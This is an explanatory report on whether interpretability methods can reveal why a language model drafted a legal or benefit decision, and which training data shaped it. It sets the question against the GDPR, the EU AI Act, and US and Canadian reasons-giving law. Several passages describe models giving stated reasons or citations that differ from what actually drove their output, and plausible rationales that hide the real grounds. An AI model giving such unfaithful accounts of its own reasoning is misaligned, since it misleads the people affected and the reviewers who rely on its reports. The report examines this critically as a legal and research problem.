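# Whether interpretability can show the reasons and training data behind a language model's output well enough for legal decisions

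## How a language model produces an answer and what could be explained about it

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which enables it to write answers, summaries and letters. Courts, benefit offices and other public authorities now use these models in work that leads to public decisions, meaning decisions by a court or authority that affect a person's rights, benefits or duties. The law often requires the authority to explain such decisions. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. The question is whether its methods can show why a model produced a particular text, and which training documents influenced that text, well enough to meet these legal requirements.

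In an invented case, a woman with a spinal condition applies for a disability benefit that the law grants to people who cannot walk 50 metres without resting. She writes on the application form that she walks to a shop 200 metres from her home. In a report in her file, a physiotherapist mentions that she rests on the way, but not how soon. The file also holds an office note that she missed an assessment appointment, which has no bearing on entitlement. A language model drafts a letter refusing the benefit because she can walk 200 metres, and an official signs it. The applicant writes back to ask why the agency refused her and what material the model relied on.

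Nevada comes close to this in practice. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described a Google tool that reviews the evidence in an unemployment-benefit appeal, checks state law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. A human referee must then approve the ruling. The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director says these faults are now fixed. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, argues that claimants cannot opt out and may never learn why they got a wrong answer.

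### From case file to letter

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The input text is called the prompt. In the benefit case, it would contain the agency's standing instructions (draft a decision letter, cite the rule), the case file, and probably some documents that a search program fetched when the question was asked, a step called retrieval. Nevada planned to use retrieval in its tool. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the state would connect an existing model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals instead of training a new one.

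The network converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers to make new lists. Most of the multipliers are the model's weights, which are fixed by training and are the same for every applicant. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from one applicant's file to the next. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

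The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages in which the weights get their values. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token in billions or trillions of examples. After each batch, the developer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. In post-training, the developer refines the weights with more selective material, consisting of example answers to imitate and rewards for responses that people or automatic checks rate well. An agency could then tune the model further on its own past decisions.

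Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises the number *e* to the power of each result, and scales the resulting values so that they add up to one. Suppose the draft has reached "we have decided to" and the only possible next tokens are "refuse", with a score of 2, and "grant", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "refuse" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 its probability is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes scores for the next one, a cycle that repeats several hundred times for a one-page letter.

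If the letter to the applicant opens with the outcome, the model produces every ground for the refusal after the word "refuse", so each ground is in effect a likely continuation of a refusal. Many current models change this order by first writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. But the chain of thought is itself output, produced token by token in the same way, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it displays.

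The random draw means that the same file can yield different letters. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, should prevent this, and sometimes nearly does. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three leading models re-mark Thai bar-exam essays three times each at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between each model's own marks was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The variation was larger in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice under identical settings, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. The two lists overlapped by 78.3%, where 100% means identical lists, compared with 88.1% for two human experts doing the same job. Listing issues freely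 leaves more room for variation than picking a category, but category labels changed too when *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeated requests to label legal documents. Gemini-3.5-Flash changed 6 of 90 labels under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another. None of these experiments measured how often a benefit refusal would turn into a grant, but they make it unsafe to assume that a second run would have refused the same applicant.

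### Four answers to "why?"

The applicant's question has at least four good answers, and the word "explanation" covers all of them.

The agency will most naturally reply with a justification, that is, the facts and rules that support a decision, whether or not they caused it. Here those are the applicant's own statement about the shop and the 50-metre rule. Anyone can check a justification against the file and the statute book without knowing anything about the model. A lawyer's check also covers the rule's legal history. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), on retrieval in legal work, examines the chain of official acts that gives an answer its legal force: which body enacted the rule, what later amended it, and whether it was still in force. A model could quote the rule correctly without providing any of this information.

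The actual cause is whatever brought the output about, inside the model or in its input. It may have been the sentence about the shop, or it may have been the note about the missed appointment, if letters that mention missed appointments tended to end in refusal in the text the model learned from. The applicant would receive the same letter either way, with the same correct reference to the 50-metre rule. Chance can also be among the causes if the scores for refusing and granting were close. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. A well-argued letter is weak evidence that the explanation it gives is faithful. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) found that a model's naming of a legal authority is a poor guide to whether its verdict depended on that authority.

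The reasons people give for their decisions can also differ from the actual causes. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave judges an appeal to decide, varying both the precedent and how sympathetic one party appeared, and *Judge AI* (2026) gave the same materials to a GPT model. Neither the judges, nor a group of law students, nor the model mentioned sympathy in their stated reasons. This is expected for the students and the model, because only precedent had affected their decisions, but sympathy had affected the judges' rulings. The sample was small, at 31 judges, but the result is a reason not to hold the model to a standard that people are only assumed to meet.

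A counterfactual explanation states what change in the facts would have changed the result. For example, it might state that the model would have drafted a grant if the physiotherapist had written that the applicant has to rest within the first 50 metres. One can test such a claim by altering the file, running the model many times and checking whether the proportion of refusals changes. A single rerun proves little because the output depends partly on a random draw. Counterfactuals and causes are related but distinct. Several different changes might each have reversed the refusal, and some of them, such as a different diagnosis, would give the applicant no recourse, meaning no way to get a different result by acting on the explanation.

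Her second question is about where the material came from. Some of the text behind the letter was in the prompt, including whatever the search program retrieved, and the agency can keep a copy of that. The rest was training data, which influenced the letter through the model's weights. The model may have taken the 50-metre threshold from the official guidance in the prompt, or from an advice website in its pretraining data that described an older version of the benefit. When the two agree, the wording of the letter doesn't show which one the model used.

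Atakishiyev and colleagues separate local explainability, which concerns a single output, from mechanistic interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings. The applicant wants a local explanation. One of the main disputes is whether anyone can give her a faithful one without a good deal of mechanistic interpretability.

### Deciding, drafting and giving evidence

How much each of the four answers matters depends on the job the model did. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests built on Korean court decisions, distinguishes judicial assistance, where a model supplies facts, doctrine or evidence to a human decision-maker, from judicial substitution, where it makes a determination reserved to the judge. The demand for the actual cause is strongest in substitution, because there is no human decision-maker to ask for reasons. In the invented case, if the missed appointment decided the outcome,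 no human weighed the 50-metre rule and found it unmet, and the grounds in the letter describe a deliberation that did not take place.

Public bodies generally say that they use AI to assist human decision-makers, not to replace them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales in October 2026, promises that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that a US Veterans Affairs official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) says that its appeals tool summarises and recommends while referees keep full authority, though this document is an awards submission, written to present the department's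 work favourably.

When a model drafts a letter giving reasons for somebody else's decision, its internal workings explain perhaps only the letter's wording. The applicant needs to know whether the letter matches the grounds on which the decision-maker acted. If a conventional rule-based program made the decision, one can compare the letter with the rule the program applied. The comparison is harder when a person made the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about models' accounts of human choices, distinguishes predicting a choice, composing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what produced it, and argues that success at the first two does not establish the third. If an official refuses a claim on a hunch and has a model supply the grounds, the letter will be fluent but will not give the actual reason for the refusal.

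A tool meant only for drafting can also end up deciding the case. The Nevada referee starts from a finished ruling, and an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that checking it can take 10 to 30 minutes, whereas simple appeals took as little as 10 minutes without the tool. A referee who does the full check can adopt the draft's reasons as their own, but one who is short of time has an incentive to sign without it. PYMNTS reported that two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, confirmed that AI-generated material from their chambers had entered decisions without the normal checks. Quebec's courts have responded to this danger with a much stricter rule than Nevada's. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) recounts that their joint guidelines forbid judges to use generative AI to determine an outcome or draft reasons, though judges may use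 it to revise or translate text they have already written.

The third use is as evidence. A party might offer a model's answer to show how ordinary people would understand a contract term, or, in the benefit case, the agency might give a tribunal a model's summary of the medical records as proof of how far the applicant can walk. The output is not a decision, so no one has to give reasons for it, but the other side will want to know whether it is reliable and what it is based on. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper on using models to estimate how people would judge legal questions, offers some evidence of reliability. It found that answers converged across model families, settings and phrasings of the prompt, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. This convergence rules out the quirk of a single product, but it is weaker evidence against errors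 the models share, because their developers draw on much the same public text. Training data therefore matters more for this use than it would if an official had independently checked the point.

### Why nobody can simply look the answer up

A language model's output is difficult to explain, even though the model is a computer program and anyone who holds a copy can record every number it calculates while producing a letter. For a conventional benefits program, such a record would be enough to explain the decision. If the program rejects claims when the walking distance exceeds 50 metres, a programmer wrote that rule on purpose, and an auditor can find it in the code.

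A language model has no line of code that states a rule of benefit law. Its code is a short, general set of instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same code runs whatever the model is writing. Everything specific to benefit law is in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the network finds its own patterns during training, instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 trillion multiplications and additions to write a 500-token letter. All of them can be logged, but the applicant could learn nothing from the log until someone had worked out what the numbers represent. No weight is labelled with a concept such as "walking distance" or "missed appointment". A single concept is usually spread over many weights, and a single weight usually contributes to many concepts.

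Tracing an output back to the training data is even harder. Each final weight is its starting value plus the sum of all the small adjustments made during training, and the individual adjustments can't be recovered from the weight alone. An old benefits handbook may have changed billions of weights by a tiny amount, and millions of other documents changed them too. Sometimes a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, which is called memorisation, and a search of the training data will then find at least a possible source. If the model composed a new sentence, there may be no matching passage to find. Even a developer who still has every training document has no index linking the letter to them.

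Most agencies can explain even less than the developer can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent across the industry, and public bodies commonly use a vendor's model unmodified. The staff chatbot that the US Social Security Administration introduced in 2025 runs on an OpenAI model that was not trained on the agency's own data, according to an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW (2025). Such an agency could give the applicant the prompt and the list of retrieved documents, if it had kept them, but it would have to ask the company about anything that came from the model's weights.

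## What the law requires when a decision must be explained

The agency in the benefit case may have to question the company that built its model, depending on how much it must explain to the applicant. Several bodies of law, most of them older than language models, require decisions to be explained. They differ in which decisions they cover and in how much the affected person can demand.

### What reasons are for

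In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), its leading judgment on how courts review administrative decisions, the Supreme Court of Canada said that having to write reasons makes officials examine their thinking more carefully. It said that reasons also show the people affected that somebody considered their arguments, and let a court check whether the decision was lawful. The court also linked reasons to officials' authority, because those who exercise public power must justify it to the people subject to it.

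A letter drafted by a language model can serve some of these purposes but not others. If the official decides to refuse and then has the model write the reasons, writing them doesn't make anyone think more carefully about the decision, though a court could still review the letter. The applicant's ability to contest the decision depends more heavily on whether the stated reason is true. If the letter says she was refused because she can walk 200 metres, she will send evidence about how soon she has to rest. That evidence won't address the actual reason if the note about the missed appointment led to the refusal.

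*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, bases its case entirely on people's need to contest decisions. It argues that an explanation must let people recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether a complaint is worth making. On this view, what an explanation must contain depends on the right it supports. Someone entitled to challenge discrimination needs to know which characteristics affected the decision, and someone entitled to correct an error needs to see the data.

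### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union took much the same approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), which interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefit agency would normally need a law authorising the automated decision, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

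The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting".

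In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

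- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also said the company should give CK a list of scores produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her over a payment of 10 euros a month because of the assessment it received. The Vienna court doubted that the company had described the real assessment. It asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine that the decision was actually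 based on it.

The Court of Justice reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for an automated decision before they contest it do not get the full protection the right to contest is meant to provide. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached in the person's case. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain that result.

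The phrase "actually applied" calls for a faithful explanation, in this report's sense, so an invented account would not be enough even if it were plausible and consistent with the file. The Court applied this requirement to CK's conflicting results. If she had never received the profile that the operator saw, her general right of access to her own data would entitle her to it. The company also had to explain why that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent her.

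The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The company does not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step of the process. It must provide an explanation even if its system is complicated. The person must at least be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, might be clear enough. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

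The judgment did not adopt the expert's list. The formula, which was the second item on the list, would not be enough by itself and might not be necessary. The company must explain the process truthfully, but the Court's answer does not say that the person receiving the explanation must be able to verify it. The Court said that people can check the accuracy of their own data through the general right of access, but this would not show CK whether the company had described its scoring rule truthfully.

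Trade secrecy cannot justify a blanket refusal either. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR forbids such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. A judge or regulator can therefore examine a system that the affected person may never see.

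### From a scoring formula to a language model

Dun & Bradstreet's method had factors, values and a formula, so the principles it applied were definite and the company could have looked them up. A language model has no comparable rule to look up, so the "actually applied" condition is much harder to meet. An agency could accurately describe its procedure by saying that an official uploaded the file, a search program fetched the guidance, and the model drafted a letter. But to state the principles by which the model favoured "refuse" over "grant", the agency would need evidence about what caused the model to do so.

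The duty to identify the data used also works differently for a language model. A credit formula either uses the applicant's address or ignores it, but a language model processes every token in the file, including the note about the missed appointment. A list of the data "used" would therefore be a copy of the whole file. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the duty a little more strongly than the judgment does, as covering which data the system used "and how they have been used". The summary is not binding, but its wording is closer to what the benefit applicant would need to know.

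These GDPR rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency whose officials sign every letter will argue that its decisions fall outside the rules, but a signature may not be enough. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry, explains that a human takes a decision out of Article 22 only if that person has both the training and the power to depart from the machine's proposal. It also cites the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself when a third party's choice to contract with someone depended heavily on it. By analogy, a draft refusal that officials almost always sign might count as the decision. An official who reads the file and sometimes overrules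 the model probably takes the case outside Article 22, even if the draft influences them.

The GDPR may change. A draft regulation that would amend it and other digital laws was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, an article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Kowalski, 2026).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations, so the benefit agency would have to answer even if it bought the model from a vendor.

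The right under Article 86 applies only when a deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to decide whether someone is entitled to essential public benefits, as well as some systems used in the administration of justice. National or EU law can create exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR covers fully automated decisions and Article 86 covers the rest.

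How much a model must influence a decision for Article 86 to apply is debatable. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. But Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 covers any use that could by its nature materially influence the result, because otherwise the article would add nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR as the Court now reads it.

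A vendor might also try to keep a drafting tool off the high-risk list. As Kowalski explains, Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk and does a limited job, such as preparing for an assessment or improving work that a human has already completed. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. A tool that polishes an official's finished letter has a good claim to it, but one that reads the file and proposes an outcome does not. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and human involvement does not change it.

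Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most legal writers apply the exemption to Article 86, although the article doesn't mention the exemption. The objection is that an agency could defeat the right to an explanation just by asserting that its use of the tool was minor. Wendehorst and Dorffner would therefore apply the exemption when the provider's system qualifies for it from the outset, but not when a deployer of a high-risk system says it used the system only for a minor task.

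Even where Article 86 applies, it may require less explanation of the model's workings than the GDPR does, because it does not contain the words "actually applied". An agency could say that the model summarised the file and proposed a refusal, and that the official refused the claim because the applicant can walk more than 50 metres. That would cover the model's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the model proposed a refusal. BEUC argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86 because both concern a right to "meaningful" explanation. The argument from shared wording and purpose is reasonable, but BEUC campaigns for strong consumer rights and asks in its paper for official guidelines to establish the point.

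### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed several other dates. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone it.

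For now, though, the Article 86 right to an explanation applies to few systems, if any. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An agency that received a request in December 2026 could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that the legislature did not change the date Article 86 takes effect. The agency's argument fits the wording better, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk.

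Lawyers do not appear to have argued the point in public. The tracker page artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the August 2026 date without comment. Two law firms discuss the delay but not Article 86. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the delay as covering obligations for Annex III systems in general, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns readers to check each provision separately instead of assuming a blanket postponement.

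Public bodies may have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that installs a benefits tool in early 2027 and leaves its design alone might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030. It could owe one sooner if the tool's underlying language model is replaced with a newer one and that counts as a significant change.

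The delay also postpones a duty that helps people use Article 86. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system made or assisted a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that people will often learn of the system's use only from this notice. Because Article 26 is in the postponed part of Chapter III, an applicant may currently receive no notice under the AI Act that would prompt them to request an explanation.

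### Reasons on the record in the United States

In American administrative law, the duty to explain a decision does not generally depend on whether a machine took part. The federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency that denies a written application to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. After a formal hearing, the agency must state its findings and the reasons for them on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. A court must set aside a decision that is arbitrary or capricious. A separate statute requires unfavourable decisions on Social Security disability claims to include a discussion of the evidence and the reasons for the decision, in understandable language.

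In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency's explanation to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court rejected the withdrawal partly because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. An agency also acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In the benefit case, a letter that omitted the physiotherapist's report could be challenged on the first of these grounds, and a refusal based on the missed appointment on the last.

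The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on. If those grounds fail, a court generally cannot substitute better ones, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply them during the lawsuit. Once an official signs a letter drafted by a model, the letter's grounds become the agency's, and the agency has to defend them even if the model produced them as a plausible continuation of a refusal. If the agency asks the model months later why it refused, the explanation would usually come too late to count.

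The Administrative Procedure Act binds federal agencies, so it does not govern Nevada's unemployment appeals. State agencies must follow their own statutes and the constitutional guarantee of due process. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned people whose welfare payments New York was about to stop. The Supreme Court required the decision-maker to give reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but this statement could be short and did not have to be a full legal opinion. The decision had to rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

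### Canada's requirement that the reasons carry the decision

In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. Canada grants citizenship to almost everyone born there but excludes the children of diplomats and certain other employees of foreign governments, and the registrar of citizenship decided that this exclusion covered him. The Court found the decision unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong indications that the exclusion applied only to the children of people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

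According to the judgment, a reasonable decision rests on a coherent chain of analysis and is justified in light of the facts and law that constrain the decision-maker. Where the law requires reasons, the outcome must be defensible and the reasons given must justify it to the people it affects. A court should not replace flawed reasoning with its own. Courts read the reasons together with the record and do not expect perfection, but the more a decision affects someone's life, the more the reasons must address those consequences.

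Canadian law does not require written reasons for every administrative decision. Where it does, a fluent draft from a language model may appear to meet the standard but fail to address the argument that mattered most to the applicant. The test in the judgment is whether the reasons grapple with the central issues the parties raised, and a court can check this by comparing the letter with the file, without access to the model. This makes the Canadian test easier to apply to model-drafted decisions than the GDPR's, but a court can miss a hidden influence, such as the missed appointment, if the letter is otherwise sound.

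### The applicant's data and the training data

The GDPR rules cover what data the agency holds about the applicant and how an automated process used it. They do not give her a right to see the documents a model was trained on. The case came closest to this issue when the Vienna court asked whether a person must receive information on the origin of a system's parameters, but the Court of Justice did not include it in its answer. If the applicant's personal data were in the training set, she could ask the responsible company for access to that data, but this would not tell her which texts had influenced the letter.

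Article 86 does not mention training data. BEUC suggests that an explanation should allow people to discover that a system used biased data or was not properly validated. That would require general information about the training data, but it would not require linking a particular document to a particular refusal. Copyright law and the AI Act's rules on disclosing training content do concern training documents, but they serve purposes other than explaining decisions.

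The American rules go further in one respect, because they control which facts a decision may rest on. Suppose the letter includes a claim that people with the applicant's diagnosis can usually walk farther than they report, and this claim appears nowhere in the file or the retrieved guidance. The model must have produced it from its weights, whether it learned the claim or made it up. In a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may take official notice of a material fact outside the evidence, but it must give a party who asks in time a chance to show the contrary. The agency would therefore have to put the claim to the applicant rather than treat it as background knowledge, but it would not have to find the training document behind the claim. For most legal purposes, an independent source that supports the fact is more useful than the document the model learned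 it from.

### Five separate tests

These duties combine different requirements, and an explanation can meet one while failing another. For example, a clear letter about the 50-metre rule could satisfy a reviewing court even if it gave the wrong cause for the refusal. The table lists each requirement with an example of failure.

| Test | What the explanation must do | Main legal basis | How it could fail in the benefit case |
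|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to the process | Describe how the system or official actually reached the result | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as read by the Court of Justice of the European Union | The letter cites walking distance, but the missed appointment produced the refusal |
| Intelligibility | Be concise and plain enough for the affected person to understand | GDPR Articles 12 and 15; AI Act Article 86; US disability benefits law | The agency sends the applicant a log of the model's calculations |
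| Use for contest | Give the person enough to argue against the result | GDPR Articles 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86 | The letter says the evidence was insufficient and does not mention the 50-metre rule |
| Reviewability | Let a court check the stated grounds against the law and the record | US Administrative Procedure Act, *Chenery* and *State Farm*; *Vavilov* in Canada | The letter ignores the physiotherapist's report |
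| Disclosure of material relied on | Identify the data, evidence and outside facts behind the decision | GDPR Article 15 for the person's own data; *Goldberg* and the Administrative Procedure Act for evidence and outside facts | The agency kept no copy of the retrieved documents, or the letter relies on a medical claim found nowhere in the file |

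## Whether a sound justification is enough or the actual cause must be known

Most of these tests concern what the decision letter contains, so a judge can apply them without knowing how the model works. Some legal scholars argue that nobody needs to know, because the law requires only a sound justification. On that view, an agency can let a language model draft its reasons and doesn't need interpretability to defend them in court. But if the actual cause also matters, the applicant in the benefit case could receive a letter with sound reasons even though the refusal was unlawful.

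### The case for judging the reasons alone

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue that an explanation in administrative law serves to justify a decision rather than to explain whoever made it. In their view, the reasons that count are the institution's. An official defending a refusal reconstructs the agency's grounds, such as the 50-metre rule, and leaves out personal motives.

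Nobody knows in mechanistic detail how a brain reaches a legal decision, and courts have never asked. Under what Slosser and Olsen call the universal inscrutability argument, human decision-makers are black boxes too, so an authority that uses a model owes no more explanation than the law already requires. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a paper on loan decisions, Górski (2026) similarly argues that we do not expect judges to hand over a record of their firing neurons or report how their minds wandered during a case. Górski separates how a judge arrives at a conclusion, including any intuitions and biases (the context of discovery), from how the judge defends it with statutes and precedents in the ruling (the context of justification).

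The remaining premise is that anyone can check a justification from its text alone. Slosser and Olsen would judge a justification by the quality of its reasons, "and only that". They would compare a model's reasons with a human's, much as Alan Turing proposed to compare a machine's conversation with a person's. If the model's reasons were as good as an official's, its letter would pass, whatever went on inside the model.

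Slosser and Olsen add that a model might even be preferable to a person, because people tend to invent explanations for their conduct afterwards. They see this tendency as a major reason why the law came to require reasoned, reviewable decisions. The experiment described earlier supports their claim about people, since sympathy affected the judges' rulings but appeared in none of their stated reasons.

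### What the comparison with brains leaves out

Slosser and Olsen quote and respond to a 2023 paper by Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who accept that brain chemistry does not justify a decision. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi think administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, which are considerations that favour a decision and that the official actually took into account. In their view, humans are not black boxes in this respect, because we routinely ask people for their reasons and scrutinise the answers.

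Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two levels of explanation. A list of the neurons that fired in an official's brain would not help the applicant, and neither would a log of a model's multiplications. But courts do consider claims about people's reasons, such as "The official refused because you missed an appointment." The corresponding claim about a model is that the note about the missed appointment raised the probability of "refuse". The comparison with brains shows that nobody needs the log, but the applicant may still have a use for the claim about the appointment.

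Slosser and Olsen reply that a person's motives are hidden too and may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. American courts partly agree, because they ordinarily refuse to examine officials' thought processes, but they make an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary had defended a plan to ask about citizenship in the census by saying that the data would help to enforce voting rights law. The US Supreme Court found that reason contrived and sent the decision back, although the stated purpose was lawful. It said that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". This result cannot be explained if only the quality of the reasons matters.

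Opposite outcomes may also both have sound justifications. The evidence in the benefit case is unclear, so a model could write a good letter either way. A refusal could cite the claimant's 200-metre walk to the shop. A grant could be based on the physiotherapist having seen her rest on the way, and on the lack of any evidence in the file that she can manage 50 metres without stopping. A tribunal could find both letters reasonable, but neither would show why the agency sent it instead of the other.

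Defenders of the argument can answer that an applicant suffers no legal wrong when the law permits both outcomes. That is true if the choice depended on something lawful, or perhaps on chance in a single case. But if missed appointments tip every close case towards refusal, the agency would be applying a rule that the legislature never made, and thousands of sound letters would hide it. Human officials can also write persuasively for either side, but a single model can apply the same hidden preference to every file in the country.

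### Reasons written for a score

The problem is most acute when one system decides and another writes the reasons. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri imagine an agency that scores disability claims by their words and their resemblance to past successful claims. The system might award the benefit to anyone with over 110 points. It might give 115 points for a combination of six diseases if nearly all past claimants with that combination had succeeded. It might then deduct 50 points for the ability to walk and adjust the score for a claimant who needs a walking frame.

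Such a score does not explain why the claimant qualifies under the law. The agency might train a chatbot on past written decisions to produce a rationale for each result. Pasquale and Malgieri reject this because the rationale would only imitate explanations that people wrote in similar cases, while the agency had decided on other grounds. They argue that due process requires an intelligible statement of the actual grounds for a decision against someone. They also argue that a model cannot reliably identify those grounds, because predicting the next token is different from understanding a text. They see a good case for excluding chatbot output from administrative and judicial decisions altogether.

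Their point about understanding may weaken as models improve. The mismatch between the score and the text does not depend on the model's ability, and a more capable model would make it harder to detect. The objection about this mismatch is weaker against a single model that reads the file, proposes an outcome and gives its grounds, because the grounds might then have influenced the outcome, though experiments would have to test whether they did.

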